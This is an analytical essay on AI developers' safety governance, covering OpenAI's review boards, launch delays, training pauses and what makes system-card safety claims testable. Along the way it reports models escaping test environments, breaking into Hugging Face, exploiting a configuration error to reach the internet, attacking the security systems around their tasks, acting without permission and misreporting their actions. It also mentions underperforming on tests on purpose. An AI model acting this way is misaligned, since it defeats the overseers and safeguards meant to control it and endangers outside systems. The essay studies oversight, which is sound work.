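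People try to get out of useful reviews as well as useless ones, since both take time, so the attempt to avoid a review is weak evidence on its own that the process was clutter. How the DSB handled the models it reviewed would be more informative. Kokotajlo thought OpenAI's safety protocols, including the DSB, rarely seemed to slow anything down. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it had learned "valuable lessons" from the GPT-4 review, but its statement gave no example of a release that the DSB had delayed or changed. Even a record of approving every model would be ambiguous, because the models might have been safe or the board might have approved anything it was given.

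Who notices a skipped review also matters. To her credit, Murati noticed because she doubted one sentence and checked it with a lawyer, but that is not a reliable safeguard. If Kokotajlo is right, users in India noticed before the reviewers did. A stronger process would assign someone to compare the list of models in use with the list of completed reviews and report any mismatch to the directors without going through the chief executive. Toner did part of this job when she requested documents, but only for features she already knew about.

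The response to a skipped review is probably the best indicator of the four, because even a serious company will occasionally miss a review. A serious company would record the lapse, find out why it happened and change something to make a repeat less likely. A company with an empty process has little reason to do this, because the review wasn't protecting anything. There is no public sign that Microsoft faced a penalty for the India test or that the companies tightened the rule afterwards, though they may have done so privately. When they described the DSB to the British government about a year later, they presented it as a working safeguard, and neither description mentioned the test.

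Outsiders could apply almost none of this at the time. Microsoft confirmed which model it had used in the India test more than three years after the test. Murati's account of GPT-4 Turbo became public about two and a half years after the model's release, and only because a wealthy competitor sued. Nobody outside the companies knows how many other reviews went smoothly, so outsiders can't use these episodes to estimate how often reviews were skipped.

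A developer could remove most of this uncertainty by publishing a short register. For each model, it would list the date outside users first had access, the date the reviewers reached a decision, and the name of anyone who granted an exception. The India test would have stood out because users had access before the reviewers reached a decision. A careless company could falsify the register, but it would have to record a specific false date, which former employees could contradict.

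## OpenAI's board safety committee: formal power and recorded use

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has much stronger legal backing than its Deployment Safety Board. The SSC is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. It can stop a release, and OpenAI has confirmed that power in writing to two state attorneys general. The committee's chair has testified that it twice formally asked for a delay. Outsiders know very little else about what it does.

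### How the committee got its powers

OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024, and Altman was a member at first. That September, after a 90-day review of the company's safety practices, the committee recommended changes that made it an independent oversight body, The Decoder reported. Altman left, so he no longer helped review his own decisions. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the independent committee. The other members were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone, and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman. Senior managers had to brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major releases.

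In 2025 OpenAI restructured so that it could raise money more easily. Its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit kept control of it. State attorneys general supervise charities, so California and Delaware could have objected. In October 2025 both agreed not to, in return for commitments that appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The main ones on safety are:

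- The committee stays with the nonprofit, and the company has to sign a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over company actions on safety and security.
- The committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models", and can do so "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' profits.
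- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings.
- The nonprofit has to tell California in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

The power to halt a release that the thresholds permit matters because OpenAI has no thresholds for many kinds of harm. Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel may have one of the most*, that his committee also considers how AI models affect people's mental health. A chatbot could seriously harm people's mental health without coming near any threshold.

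The rule about the mission is probably weaker than it looks. A director who wants an early release can't argue that it would please investors, but can argue that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals. Both arguments support the same vote, and an outsider can't check which one motivated the director.

Kolter also said that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The main change is that California can now enforce them by taking a dispute to a court in San Francisco, and the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original proposal, although the group still thought the restructuring went against the charity's mission. California can charge OpenAI for experts who review major transactions, such as a change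 of control, but the memorandum has no such provision for experts who review a model.

#### Approval, delay or request?

OpenAI and Kolter have described the committee's power in several ways. In February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* called it the authority to delay.

| | The committee's power over a release |
|---|---|
| September 2024, The Decoder | with the full board, delay it until OpenAI addresses safety concerns |
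| February 2025, OpenAI | delay it "until safety concerns are resolved" |
| October 2025, California Attorney General | approve company actions on safety; require safeguards or a halt |
| November 2025, Kolter in O'Brien | "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met" |

These descriptions could all refer loosely to one power, but the differences would matter when the members are busy. A release that needs the committee's approval waits until the members have looked at it. If the committee can only delay a release, the release goes ahead unless the members object in time, so they have to know about the problem first. A request is weaker still, because the company can refuse it.

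The memorandum is the most formal of the four sources and has the strongest wording. The contract between the nonprofit and the company should settle the question, but only the attorney general is entitled to a copy. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never publicly explained which decisions count as "safety and security".

It is also unclear whether the committee can stop a training run. Its oversight covers both development and deployment, so its approval right may extend to training, but the memorandum mentions only halting a release. A committee that acted only when a model was about to be released would have had no occasion to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during internal testing.

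### Who decides on a release

Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises the company's leadership, which makes the decisions. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can intervene after leadership decides, or earlier if it has asked to see the evidence.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of seven experts grades AI companies, recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the SAG. The argument is that the SAG is closest to the evidence, while the chief executive has the strongest commercial reasons to release a model. An override also undoes the most technical step in the process.

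But the recommendation wouldn't achieve much by itself, because a chief executive who lost the power to overrule the group could still appoint more agreeable people to it. A chief executive is also easier to hold accountable for a bad decision than an internal group whose members the public can't name. OpenAI could reasonably reply that the SSC already exists to stop a reckless override.

That reply works only if the committee finds out about the override. Overrides would be much less worrying if OpenAI had to report each one to the SSC before the release, along with the group's reasons, but outsiders can't tell whether that happens. The framework is little help because, according to Not For Private Gain, it doesn't reflect the committee's power under the October agreements to stop a deployment. Staff who relied on the framework alone could therefore misunderstand the chain of decision-making.

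OpenAI is still clearer than at least one rival about who can halt a deployment. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, can halt one independently of the executives.

### Two formal requests

In November 2025 O'Brien asked Kolter whether the committee had ever had to halt or mitigate a release. Kolter declined to answer because the committee's proceedings are confidential. Outsiders can learn little from his refusal, since a committee could keep its proceedings confidential whether or not it had ever halted a release.

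He answered under oath about six months later, in *Musk v. Altman*. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript of 12 May 2026: "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that many other times the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which had also delayed the model. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

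Kolter's testimony is better evidence than anything public about the Deployment Safety Board's decisions. He knew the facts firsthand and risked a perjury charge if he invented them. But OpenAI was a defendant, and testimony that its nonprofit could restrain the business helped its case, so he had no reason to volunteer that a delay had been trivial.

The committee's two requests for a delay are hard to interpret without the number of reviews it had done by then. The rate would be one in five if it had reviewed ten models, but one in 30 if it had reviewed 60, including minor updates. Neither rate would be clearly too low, because staff who expect hard questions may fix problems before they submit a model, so even a strict committee might seldom need to delay one.

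The reasons for the delays would be more informative than the rate. The committee might have found that a model could help someone attack a hospital's computers, or that an appendix was missing. Outsiders also don't know how long the delays lasted, or whether OpenAI changed the models or their safeguards before release. A two-day delay would have reduced risk very little if the model and its safeguards stayed the same.

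It matters which models they were, because delaying a minor product hurts OpenAI far less than delaying a flagship in the week a competitor launches one. The dates would also help. If both requests came in the committee's first few months, it may have become more lenient since. If both came after October 2025, the agreements with the attorneys general may have made the members more willing to act.

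The statement that nobody pushed back is also ambiguous. It could mean that OpenAI's managers accept the committee's authority even when its demands hurt the company. It could also mean that the committee never made such a demand, in which case nobody knows how managers would respond to one.

The less formal delays may be the best evidence in the testimony. If a request for data held up a model, the company was waiting for the committee to finish, which suggests that the committee's review was a condition of release in those cases. By contrast, Microsoft started testing GPT-4 in India without waiting for the Deployment Safety Board. Kolter's testimony can't rule out that some other model skipped the SSC, and the delays might only show that staff sent in incomplete files. Still, the testimony should make outsiders moderately more confident that the committee has some effect.

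### Time, staff and independence

All the committee's members are part-time. Kolter runs a university department and D'Angelo runs a company. Inside Philanthropy still listed D'Angelo as a member in August 2026. Until September 2026, Kolter was the committee's only AI researcher. Meanwhile, OpenAI was releasing models every few months and testing others it never released.

When the agreements came out, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. Ten months later, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. Calvin is one of that report's five signatories, so the two assessments aren't independent, and he might have missed staff whom OpenAI hasn't announced. But OpenAI could easily have corrected him by naming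 a staff member.

The nonprofit has hired people for its grant programmes. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the nonprofit's work on AI resilience, which includes funding for independent testing and safety research (OpenAI). He presumably knows the company's models well, but funding outside research is a different job from checking whether a particular model is ready.

Under the memorandum, the company has to provide the nonprofit with the people, technology and research access it reasonably requires, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee therefore seems to have a strong claim to the staff it needs, and if it lacks them, it probably can't blame the company.

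Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave a possible explanation at the trial. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it didn't. He described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain finds this worrying because the agreements make the nonprofit responsible for oversight. Taylor was answering a question about research, which an overseer doesn't have to do itself, but "grantmaking organization" is still an odd description of a nonprofit whose committee can veto the company's releases.

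Company boards are normally made up of part-time directors who depend on management for most of their information, and audit committees are no exception. But an audit committee also has an outside auditor, who examines the accounts and reports to it directly. The SSC has no publicly known equivalent. If OpenAI's staff both run the tests and write the briefing, the SAG, the leadership and the SSC may all be approving a model based on one set of results, as the reviewers of the Boeing 787's batteries did.

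#### The same people on both boards

By late October 2026, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sat on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website critical of OpenAI. For most of the SSC's time as a check on the restructured company, three of its four members sat on both boards. They could discuss the commercial side of a decision as company directors and then oversee the same decision as committee members.

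OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the overlap on the grounds that it keeps the mission and commercial success together and avoids "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because directors who sit on both boards hear about a product early, while a committee of complete outsiders might learn of it only after the launch date was fixed. The memorandum also requires these directors to take yearly training on their separate duties.

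D'Angelo's business ties to OpenAI show the drawback of the arrangement. *Not For Private Gain* describes Poe, the chatbot platform run by his company Quora, as a major customer of OpenAI, so delaying a model could affect Quora's products. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that he holds equity in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. Neither source claims that these interests changed his vote on any model, and a technology executive may understand the products better than a director with no such ties. But a confidential decision is harder to trust when one of the people making it has money at stake.

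#### What the committee knew before July

OpenAI's agents had got out of their test environments before the attack on Hugging Face, and some staff had noticed signs of it. Nobody has said publicly whether the SSC heard about this. After the attack, OpenAI said the SSC would oversee its investigation. That role is sensible, but what the SSC did before the attack is still unclear.

Either staff didn't tell the committee, so it couldn't use its legal powers when they might have helped, or they did tell it and it didn't act or took steps that failed. OpenAI could argue that a board shouldn't hear about every technical fault and that the early signs looked minor. That may be true of a single fault, but repeated escapes by unreleased models seem close to the core of a safety committee's job.

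The agreements may have contributed to the problem. Under the memorandum, the chair receives whatever safety information the company's board receives, so he learns nothing through this clause if managers tell neither board about an incident. The committee can ask questions under its general authority to oversee safety, but its members need a reason to ask, and part-time directors without staff are unlikely to find an agents' message board on their own.

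### Since September 2026

By late October 2026, the nonprofit had to have a second director who, like Kolter, did not sit on the company's board. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He joined the SSC and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

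Whether this meets the deadline depends slightly on which state's wording you read. Delaware required at least two nonprofit-only directors, including the SSC's chair, and there are now two. California's memorandum refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair, and OpenAI described an existing director giving up a seat on the company's board. Christiano was not a director in October 2025, but "current" can also mean current at the deadline. Even *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that his appointment met the requirement, while calling it the bare minimum.

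Christiano is probably a better choice for the committee's work than a strict reading would have produced. Moving an existing director would have cut the overlap by one person, but he brings technical knowledge that the committee was short of. He is also openly worried. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level.

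*OpenAI Report Card* says the timing of Christiano's appointment, soon after the Hugging Face incident, looks like public relations. A company that cared only about appearances would want a respected name at such a moment, but choosing Christiano would be risky because he could embarrass it badly by resigning in protest. He asked for no credit in advance, writing that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

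The committee's behaviour remains hard to verify. The SSC has the final say on releases such as Astra, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's reporting. If so, the committee must have cleared Astra by 3 September, six days before Christiano joined. TechCrunch had asked OpenAI what Kolter thought of the company's approach to safety after the incidents but got no reply, and Kolter had not commented publicly.

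OpenAI then made two decisions that a strong safety committee might have forced. It paused training of its most capable models in September, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it was not always honest about its actions and sometimes acted without permission (The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026)). It sounds like the kind of model that might have passed the thresholds but that the SSC could have stopped. It is equally possible that Jain's staff or the leadership stopped it before the committee saw it. In an essay published around ChatGPT's fourth birthday, OpenAI cited the September pause as a safety decision that put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* does not mention the committee having any role in the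 pause.

The company's first annual report on its mission would be a natural place to explain this. Not For Private Gain had found no such report by early September, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has published one since. The group asked for the text of the SSC's contract, its staff and budget figures, and an account of when it had used its powers and how it had learned of incidents. OpenAI doesn't have to include any of this. The memorandum requires it to report publicly on progress towards the mission at least once a year, and it might meet that requirement by describing new medicines and cheaper tutoring without mentioning the SSC.

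There are good reasons to keep some of the committee's work confidential. Staff may speak more freely in private, and a detailed account of why a model was unsafe could help an attacker. Neither reason applies to a yearly count of how many models the committee reviewed, how many it delayed and for how long. Kolter has already given part of that count in open court, with no obvious harm.

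## Launches delayed, changed or cancelled

Company posts and press reports describe other delays, most of them from 2026, in far more detail than Kolter gave about his committee's two formal requests. A real review should sometimes change a launch, and these delays make it possible to test that indicator.

A company can present almost any delay as caution, so an outsider needs to know who decided on it, what evidence they had, what the company gave up, and what changed in the model or its release. The last of these matters most, because a developer that waits six weeks and then releases the same model with the same safeguards to the same users has usually just postponed the risk.

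A delay can be justified even if the developer then launches the same model unchanged. Extra tests may find nothing wrong, or the delay may give other people time to prepare. While OpenAI was testing Astra, for example, the model found and used two previously unknown software flaws, and the company began reporting them to the software's maintainers. Once maintainers fix such flaws, the same model is slightly less dangerous. A developer that gives either reason for a delay should be able to say which tests it ran or which flaws others fixed in the meantime.

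### Testing against a launch date

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, which summarises Washington Post reporting, says the company compressed the safety tests into one week to meet a launch date its leadership had set. One source said, "We basically failed at the process." Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* reports that OpenAI invited employees to the launch party before testing started.

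OpenAI's spokeswoman replied that the launch had been stressful for its teams but that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process". A member of the preparedness team said that staff had done all the tests, but on a compressed timeline, which was "just not the best way to do it". Nobody disputes that the schedule was tight, but the two disagree about whether it made the tests worse.

The party is weak evidence, because any company has to plan a big launch in advance and can cancel a party. It would matter more if the staff believed that a bad test result couldn't change the launch date. The preparedness team member's comment is better evidence, since it came from someone who otherwise defended the process. OpenAI did hold back GPT-4o's voice feature until the autumn, citing safety tests, so a review may have changed part of the release. But an unfinished feature also gives a company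 an engineering reason to wait.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models, after allowing months for GPT-4. Less time doesn't always mean worse testing, because automated tests have become faster and testers can reuse earlier work. But a short schedule leaves little time to fix problems. If tests reveal a problem the day before a launch, the company has to release the model as it is or postpone publicly, whereas with three weeks left, engineers can fix the problem and test again without anyone outside noticing. Outsiders should therefore ask how long before the launch testing ended, as well as how long it lasted.

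### Twenty launches without a delay

Suppose a developer has reviewed 20 launches and delayed none of them. If each launch has the same independent chance *p* of a delay, the chance of seeing no delays is (1 − *p*)^20. Setting this to 5% gives the highest delay rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

So a review that would delay about one launch in seven could still delay none of 20 launches. This assumes that outsiders hear about every delay and that all the launches are alike. If outsiders hear about only half of the delays, the limit doubles to about 28%. If only five of the 20 launches were major new models and the rest were minor updates, the limit for the major ones is about 45%.

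A record without delays is still some evidence that a review is empty, but how much depends on how often a substantive review would delay a launch. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a review is substantive, and assumes that an empty one never delays anything. If a substantive review would delay 10% of launches, 20 launches without a delay lower the outsider's estimate to about 11%. If it would delay only 2%, the same record lowers the estimate to about 40%. Critics who treat the absence of delays as strong evidence of an empty review are assuming something like the 10% rate, usually without saying so.

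There is good reason to expect something closer to the second. Suppose testers find serious problems in eight of the 20 models, engineers fix seven before the final review, and the reviewers delay the eighth. The reviewers would have used their power only once, but the process would have changed eight models. The engineers may have fixed the other seven to avoid a delay.

An empty process also produces few vetoes, so an outsider would need records from before the final review to tell it from a substantive one. These could include test results for an early version and the released one, with a note of what engineers changed in between. A developer could publish such records for a single dangerous behaviour without revealing much that would help an attacker.

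### Delays with other causes

A safety review is one of several things that can postpone a launch. The table lists evidence that would point to each common cause.

| Cause | What an outsider would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Safety | a worrying result dated before the decision, then a changed safeguard and a new test |
| Engineering | missing features or outages; the launch goes ahead once the product works |
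| Computing capacity | limits on usage or sign-ups; the launch follows new capacity |
| Competition | a rival's launch just before; changes to price or features |
| Publicity | an announcement timed for an event, with no date or safeguard that anyone can check |
| Government pressure | an official request before the decision and official clearance at the end |

GPT-5.6 fits the last row. As Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, the White House asked OpenAI in June 2026 to postpone the model's launch because of concerns about its ability to find software flaws. OpenAI agreed, and the White House cleared the launch in July after technical testing and talks with the company's executives. The delay kept OpenAI's strongest model from customers for weeks. OpenAI said that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default".

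Outsiders can learn little about OpenAI's own review from this delay, since the company seems to have been ready to launch until the government intervened. The government's tests may still have reduced risk, but there is no public account of a change to the model or its safeguards between June and July. OpenAI described several layers of safeguards in GPT-5.6, but it might have built them without the government's tests.

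A company can also have several reasons for a delay at once. In September 2026 OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was straining its computers. Around the same time, Altman talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). These were separate decisions, but a company without enough computers to serve all its existing customers loses less by delaying its next model for safety. A delay would be better evidence of seriousness if the company kept it in place after it had computers to spare.

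### What changed before Astra's release

OpenAI appears to have decided on its own to slow Astra's release. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans. OpenAI knew how the government had treated GPT-5.6 two months earlier, so it may have expected a request if it did nothing. But its evidence came from its own tests, and there is no sign that officials asked first.

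The length of the delay is unknown because OpenAI hadn't announced a launch date. It released Astra 27 days after announcing the hold. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI said early on that it would eventually release the model. That was honest, but it suggests that OpenAI was deciding when and how to release Astra, not whether to.

The clearest change was to how OpenAI released Astra. At launch, it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities, and it planned wider access for defenders later. It applied a stricter version of the model's rules to accounts it considered risky. Monitors could also stop a task if the model seemed to be acting without permission, and OpenAI warned that they would sometimes stop legitimate work, which would annoy paying customers.

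It is harder to tell whether the hold changed Astra. OpenAI set traps for it based on the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. Models could attempt the task or attack the security systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, targeted those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

This difference is impressive, but it is between two models rather than between Astra before and after the hold. OpenAI credits Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, some of which affected the earliest stage of its training, so much of the improvement probably predates August. Running the same test on the versions of Astra from 7 August and 1 September would show what the hold achieved.

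OpenAI said that its new security measures came at "great cost", but it gave no figure. Experts consulted by Fortune estimated that the computing for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack cost between $4 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). That is small by the industry's standards. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At an assumed price of $2 per GPU per hour, running 100,000 of them costs $4.8 million a day, so the computing for the investigation would have cost about as much as one to three days of such a run.

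The pause in training may have cost more or less than this, depending on how OpenAI used the chips in the meantime. Leaving 100,000 GPUs idle for two weeks would cost about $67 million at the same price. But OpenAI kept running smaller experiments and its customer products, so it could have moved some of the chips to other work. The time lost against competitors probably matters more, but outsiders can't easily put a dollar figure on it.

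### Pausing training

A training pause is harder to verify than a late launch because customers don't see training. But a pause can do more to reduce risk, because a model can cause harm before it is released.

OpenAI's first response to the Hugging Face incident was broader than the two-week pause it later announced. It stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters on any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed this work item by item, resuming some under new controls and requiring further changes before other work could resume. When OpenAI described this on 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused. One would expect this from a substantive pause, since when each system could resume depended on its state and not on a single date.

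Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halted outside cybersecurity tests. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that such changes were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" and said the companies still seemed to lack serious controls to prevent incidents.

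Adler's second complaint soon looked justified in OpenAI's case. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access from an environment OpenAI thought was closed, and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI had cut its models' connections after July but kept some for logging, metrics and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that during the pause prompted by the September incident, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to look for ways out, and they found weaknesses in almost all of these services.

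The summer's security work changed real safeguards but left gaps. Those gaps don't mean the August pause was just for show, but outsiders shouldn't give full credit for a new safeguard until somebody has tried to defeat it.

The September pause produced a bigger change. OpenAI patched the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and stopped giving frontier models internet access during training. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models 11 days after the pause began, according to its statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause was short, but its length is a poor measure of how much it achieved, because removing a connection takes much less time than designing a safe one.

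OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't say so until 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. For three weeks, anyone who had seen only the announcement of the pause could not have known it was over. That was long enough to matter to people relying on the pause, such as a legislator deciding how urgently to act. The company could have prevented this with a one-line notice on the day it resumed.

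### The model OpenAI didn't release

GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example so far of a developer stopping a launch because of how a model behaved. OpenAI had planned to release it in October. On 28 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported the decision, OpenAI's Saachi Jain confirmed that the company was holding the model back. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against the model's unauthorised behaviour.

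Customers pay for persistence, so OpenAI gave up a commercial improvement because of a specific fault. Four weeks earlier, it had approved the previous release, Astra, partly because that model stayed within its permissions more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.1 Astra then fell short on the same kind of behaviour. This contrast makes the case more informative, because a test that one model passes and its successor fails is much better evidence of a substantive safety process than a test that every model passes.

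Publicity may have influenced how OpenAI talked about the decision, but it seems unlikely to be the main reason for it. The news came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and OpenAI had paused its training the week before, so holding back a model made the company look responsible. But Altman was also due to speak at OpenAI's developer conference the next day, where a new model would have been useful to announce. The Wall Street Journal also had the story first, so OpenAI may not have chosen when the news came out.

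Independent researchers mostly welcomed the decision but wanted to know more. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said OpenAI hadn't publicly explained what it meant by a model staying within its scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but said the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

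Barez also pointed out that developers can train a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared without fixing the underlying cause. If a later version passes the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, OpenAI may have fixed the behaviour, or the model may only have learned those tests. Results from new tests, preferably written by people who didn't train the model, would help outsiders tell which.

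Cancelling a release also doesn't stop a model that acts without permission from doing damage if staff keep using it for research. OpenAI would reduce more risk by saying what it has done with GPT-6.1 Astra since September, such as whether staff can still run it with access to tools.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only a limited release in the spring of 2026. Its chief executive, Amodei, later wrote on X that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter post, quotes this and notes that he made the claim months afterwards.

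Amodei estimated the size of the lead himself, and he has an interest in making the sacrifice sound large. The restriction is easier to confirm, because customers who wanted the model at the time couldn't buy it. Four months is also far longer than the hold on Astra. Outsiders would still want to know how much computing capacity Anthropic had to spare. If it couldn't have served Mythos to everyone anyway, it gave up less by restricting the model than he suggests.

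Holmberg reported that in June the White House ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable and Mythos models on national security grounds, then eased the restrictions around the start of July. The government made those decisions, so those weeks shouldn't count as evidence of Anthropic's restraint. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) calls the company's record mixed. He thinks it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act in ways that aren't obvious.

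On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which argues for slowing AI development but rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable. The essay announced several delays, and some coverage confused them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release. Other accounts, including Mathur's in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, show that Anthropic had instead postponed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November until at least January.

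Separately, Anthropic paused the general release of some new models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. It also limited one model's use inside the company while it improved its monitoring. These decisions are more informative than the six weeks because Anthropic named a safeguard that was falling short and tied the end of the wait to improving it. They would be more informative still if Anthropic had named the models and published the standard. Without the names, it is hard to interpret Anthropic's releases that autumn, including the updates to Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

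Amodei said that no incident had prompted the pretraining delay. He argued that six weeks is substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. Smaller research projects continued, and he acknowledged that they would make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

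In the meantime, Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and set up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. It also reported fixing more than 18,000 internal security issues. The count alone is weak evidence of better security, because most of the issues could have been trivial. An inspector could learn more by trying to copy something out of a restricted cluster.

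#### Was it publicity?

Anthropic's shares started trading on 19 November, 11 days before the essay. New products kept coming out, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* noted the pressure on the company to both satisfy Wall Street and keep its safety values. *Tech Trenches* reports that the shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy them that day, so the essay may not explain the rise.

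The newsletter's main complaint is that outsiders can't confirm the delay, because none of them saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. But it also reports the best evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus on 26 October, five weeks before the essay, and listed it among the risks to the business, where a false statement could have legal consequences. The author accepts that the schedule probably did move. Announcing the delay again after the listing may have been good publicity, but that doesn't mean Anthropic delayed for publicity.

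A developer could answer the complaint about dates with little effort by giving its training and launch schedule to an outside evaluator in advance. The evaluator could later confirm how far each date had moved without publishing the schedule. Amodei has said that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. If Anthropic also gave the evaluator a list of what would satisfy it, outsiders could find out whether it had met those conditions before starting.

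## System cards: which safety claims could be proved wrong

Developers take a risk when they put a specific claim in a system card, because a later result could contradict it. Other claims are worded so loosely that almost no result could contradict them.

The position paper *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) defines a frontier safety claim as a published assertion about a powerful model's safety or controllability that could inform governments, standards bodies or buyers. Examples include claims that a model hasn't crossed a threshold, that its safeguards are adequate, or that it was tested enough for release. A score on a general-knowledge test doesn't count unless the developer draws a safety conclusion from it.

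### What a testable claim contains

A claim is falsifiable if some observation could show that it is wrong. For an outsider to use a safety claim in this way, it should name five things:

- the risk, such as help with making a pathogen
- the measurement
- the effort the testers made to bring out the ability, which researchers call elicitation
- the threshold, preferably set before the test
- the result that would have changed the conclusion

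Suppose a developer writes, "We saw no concerning biological capabilities." Nobody could prove this wrong, because the developer decides what is concerning. Suppose instead it writes, "The model completed 12% of our pathogen-planning tasks with its refusals switched off and 100 attempts at each task. We had set 40% as the level that would require stronger safeguards, and we would have discarded the result if we had found the model underperforming on purpose." An outside tester who got 55% on the same tasks would have grounds to dispute this claim.

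The number of attempts matters more than it may seem. If a model has a 2% chance of completing a dangerous task on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

P(at least one success) = 1 − 0.98^*n*

If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 2% for one attempt, 18% for ten and 87% for 100. A developer that tested the model once could truthfully report that it failed, while an attacker who could recognise a success and had time for 100 attempts would probably get one.

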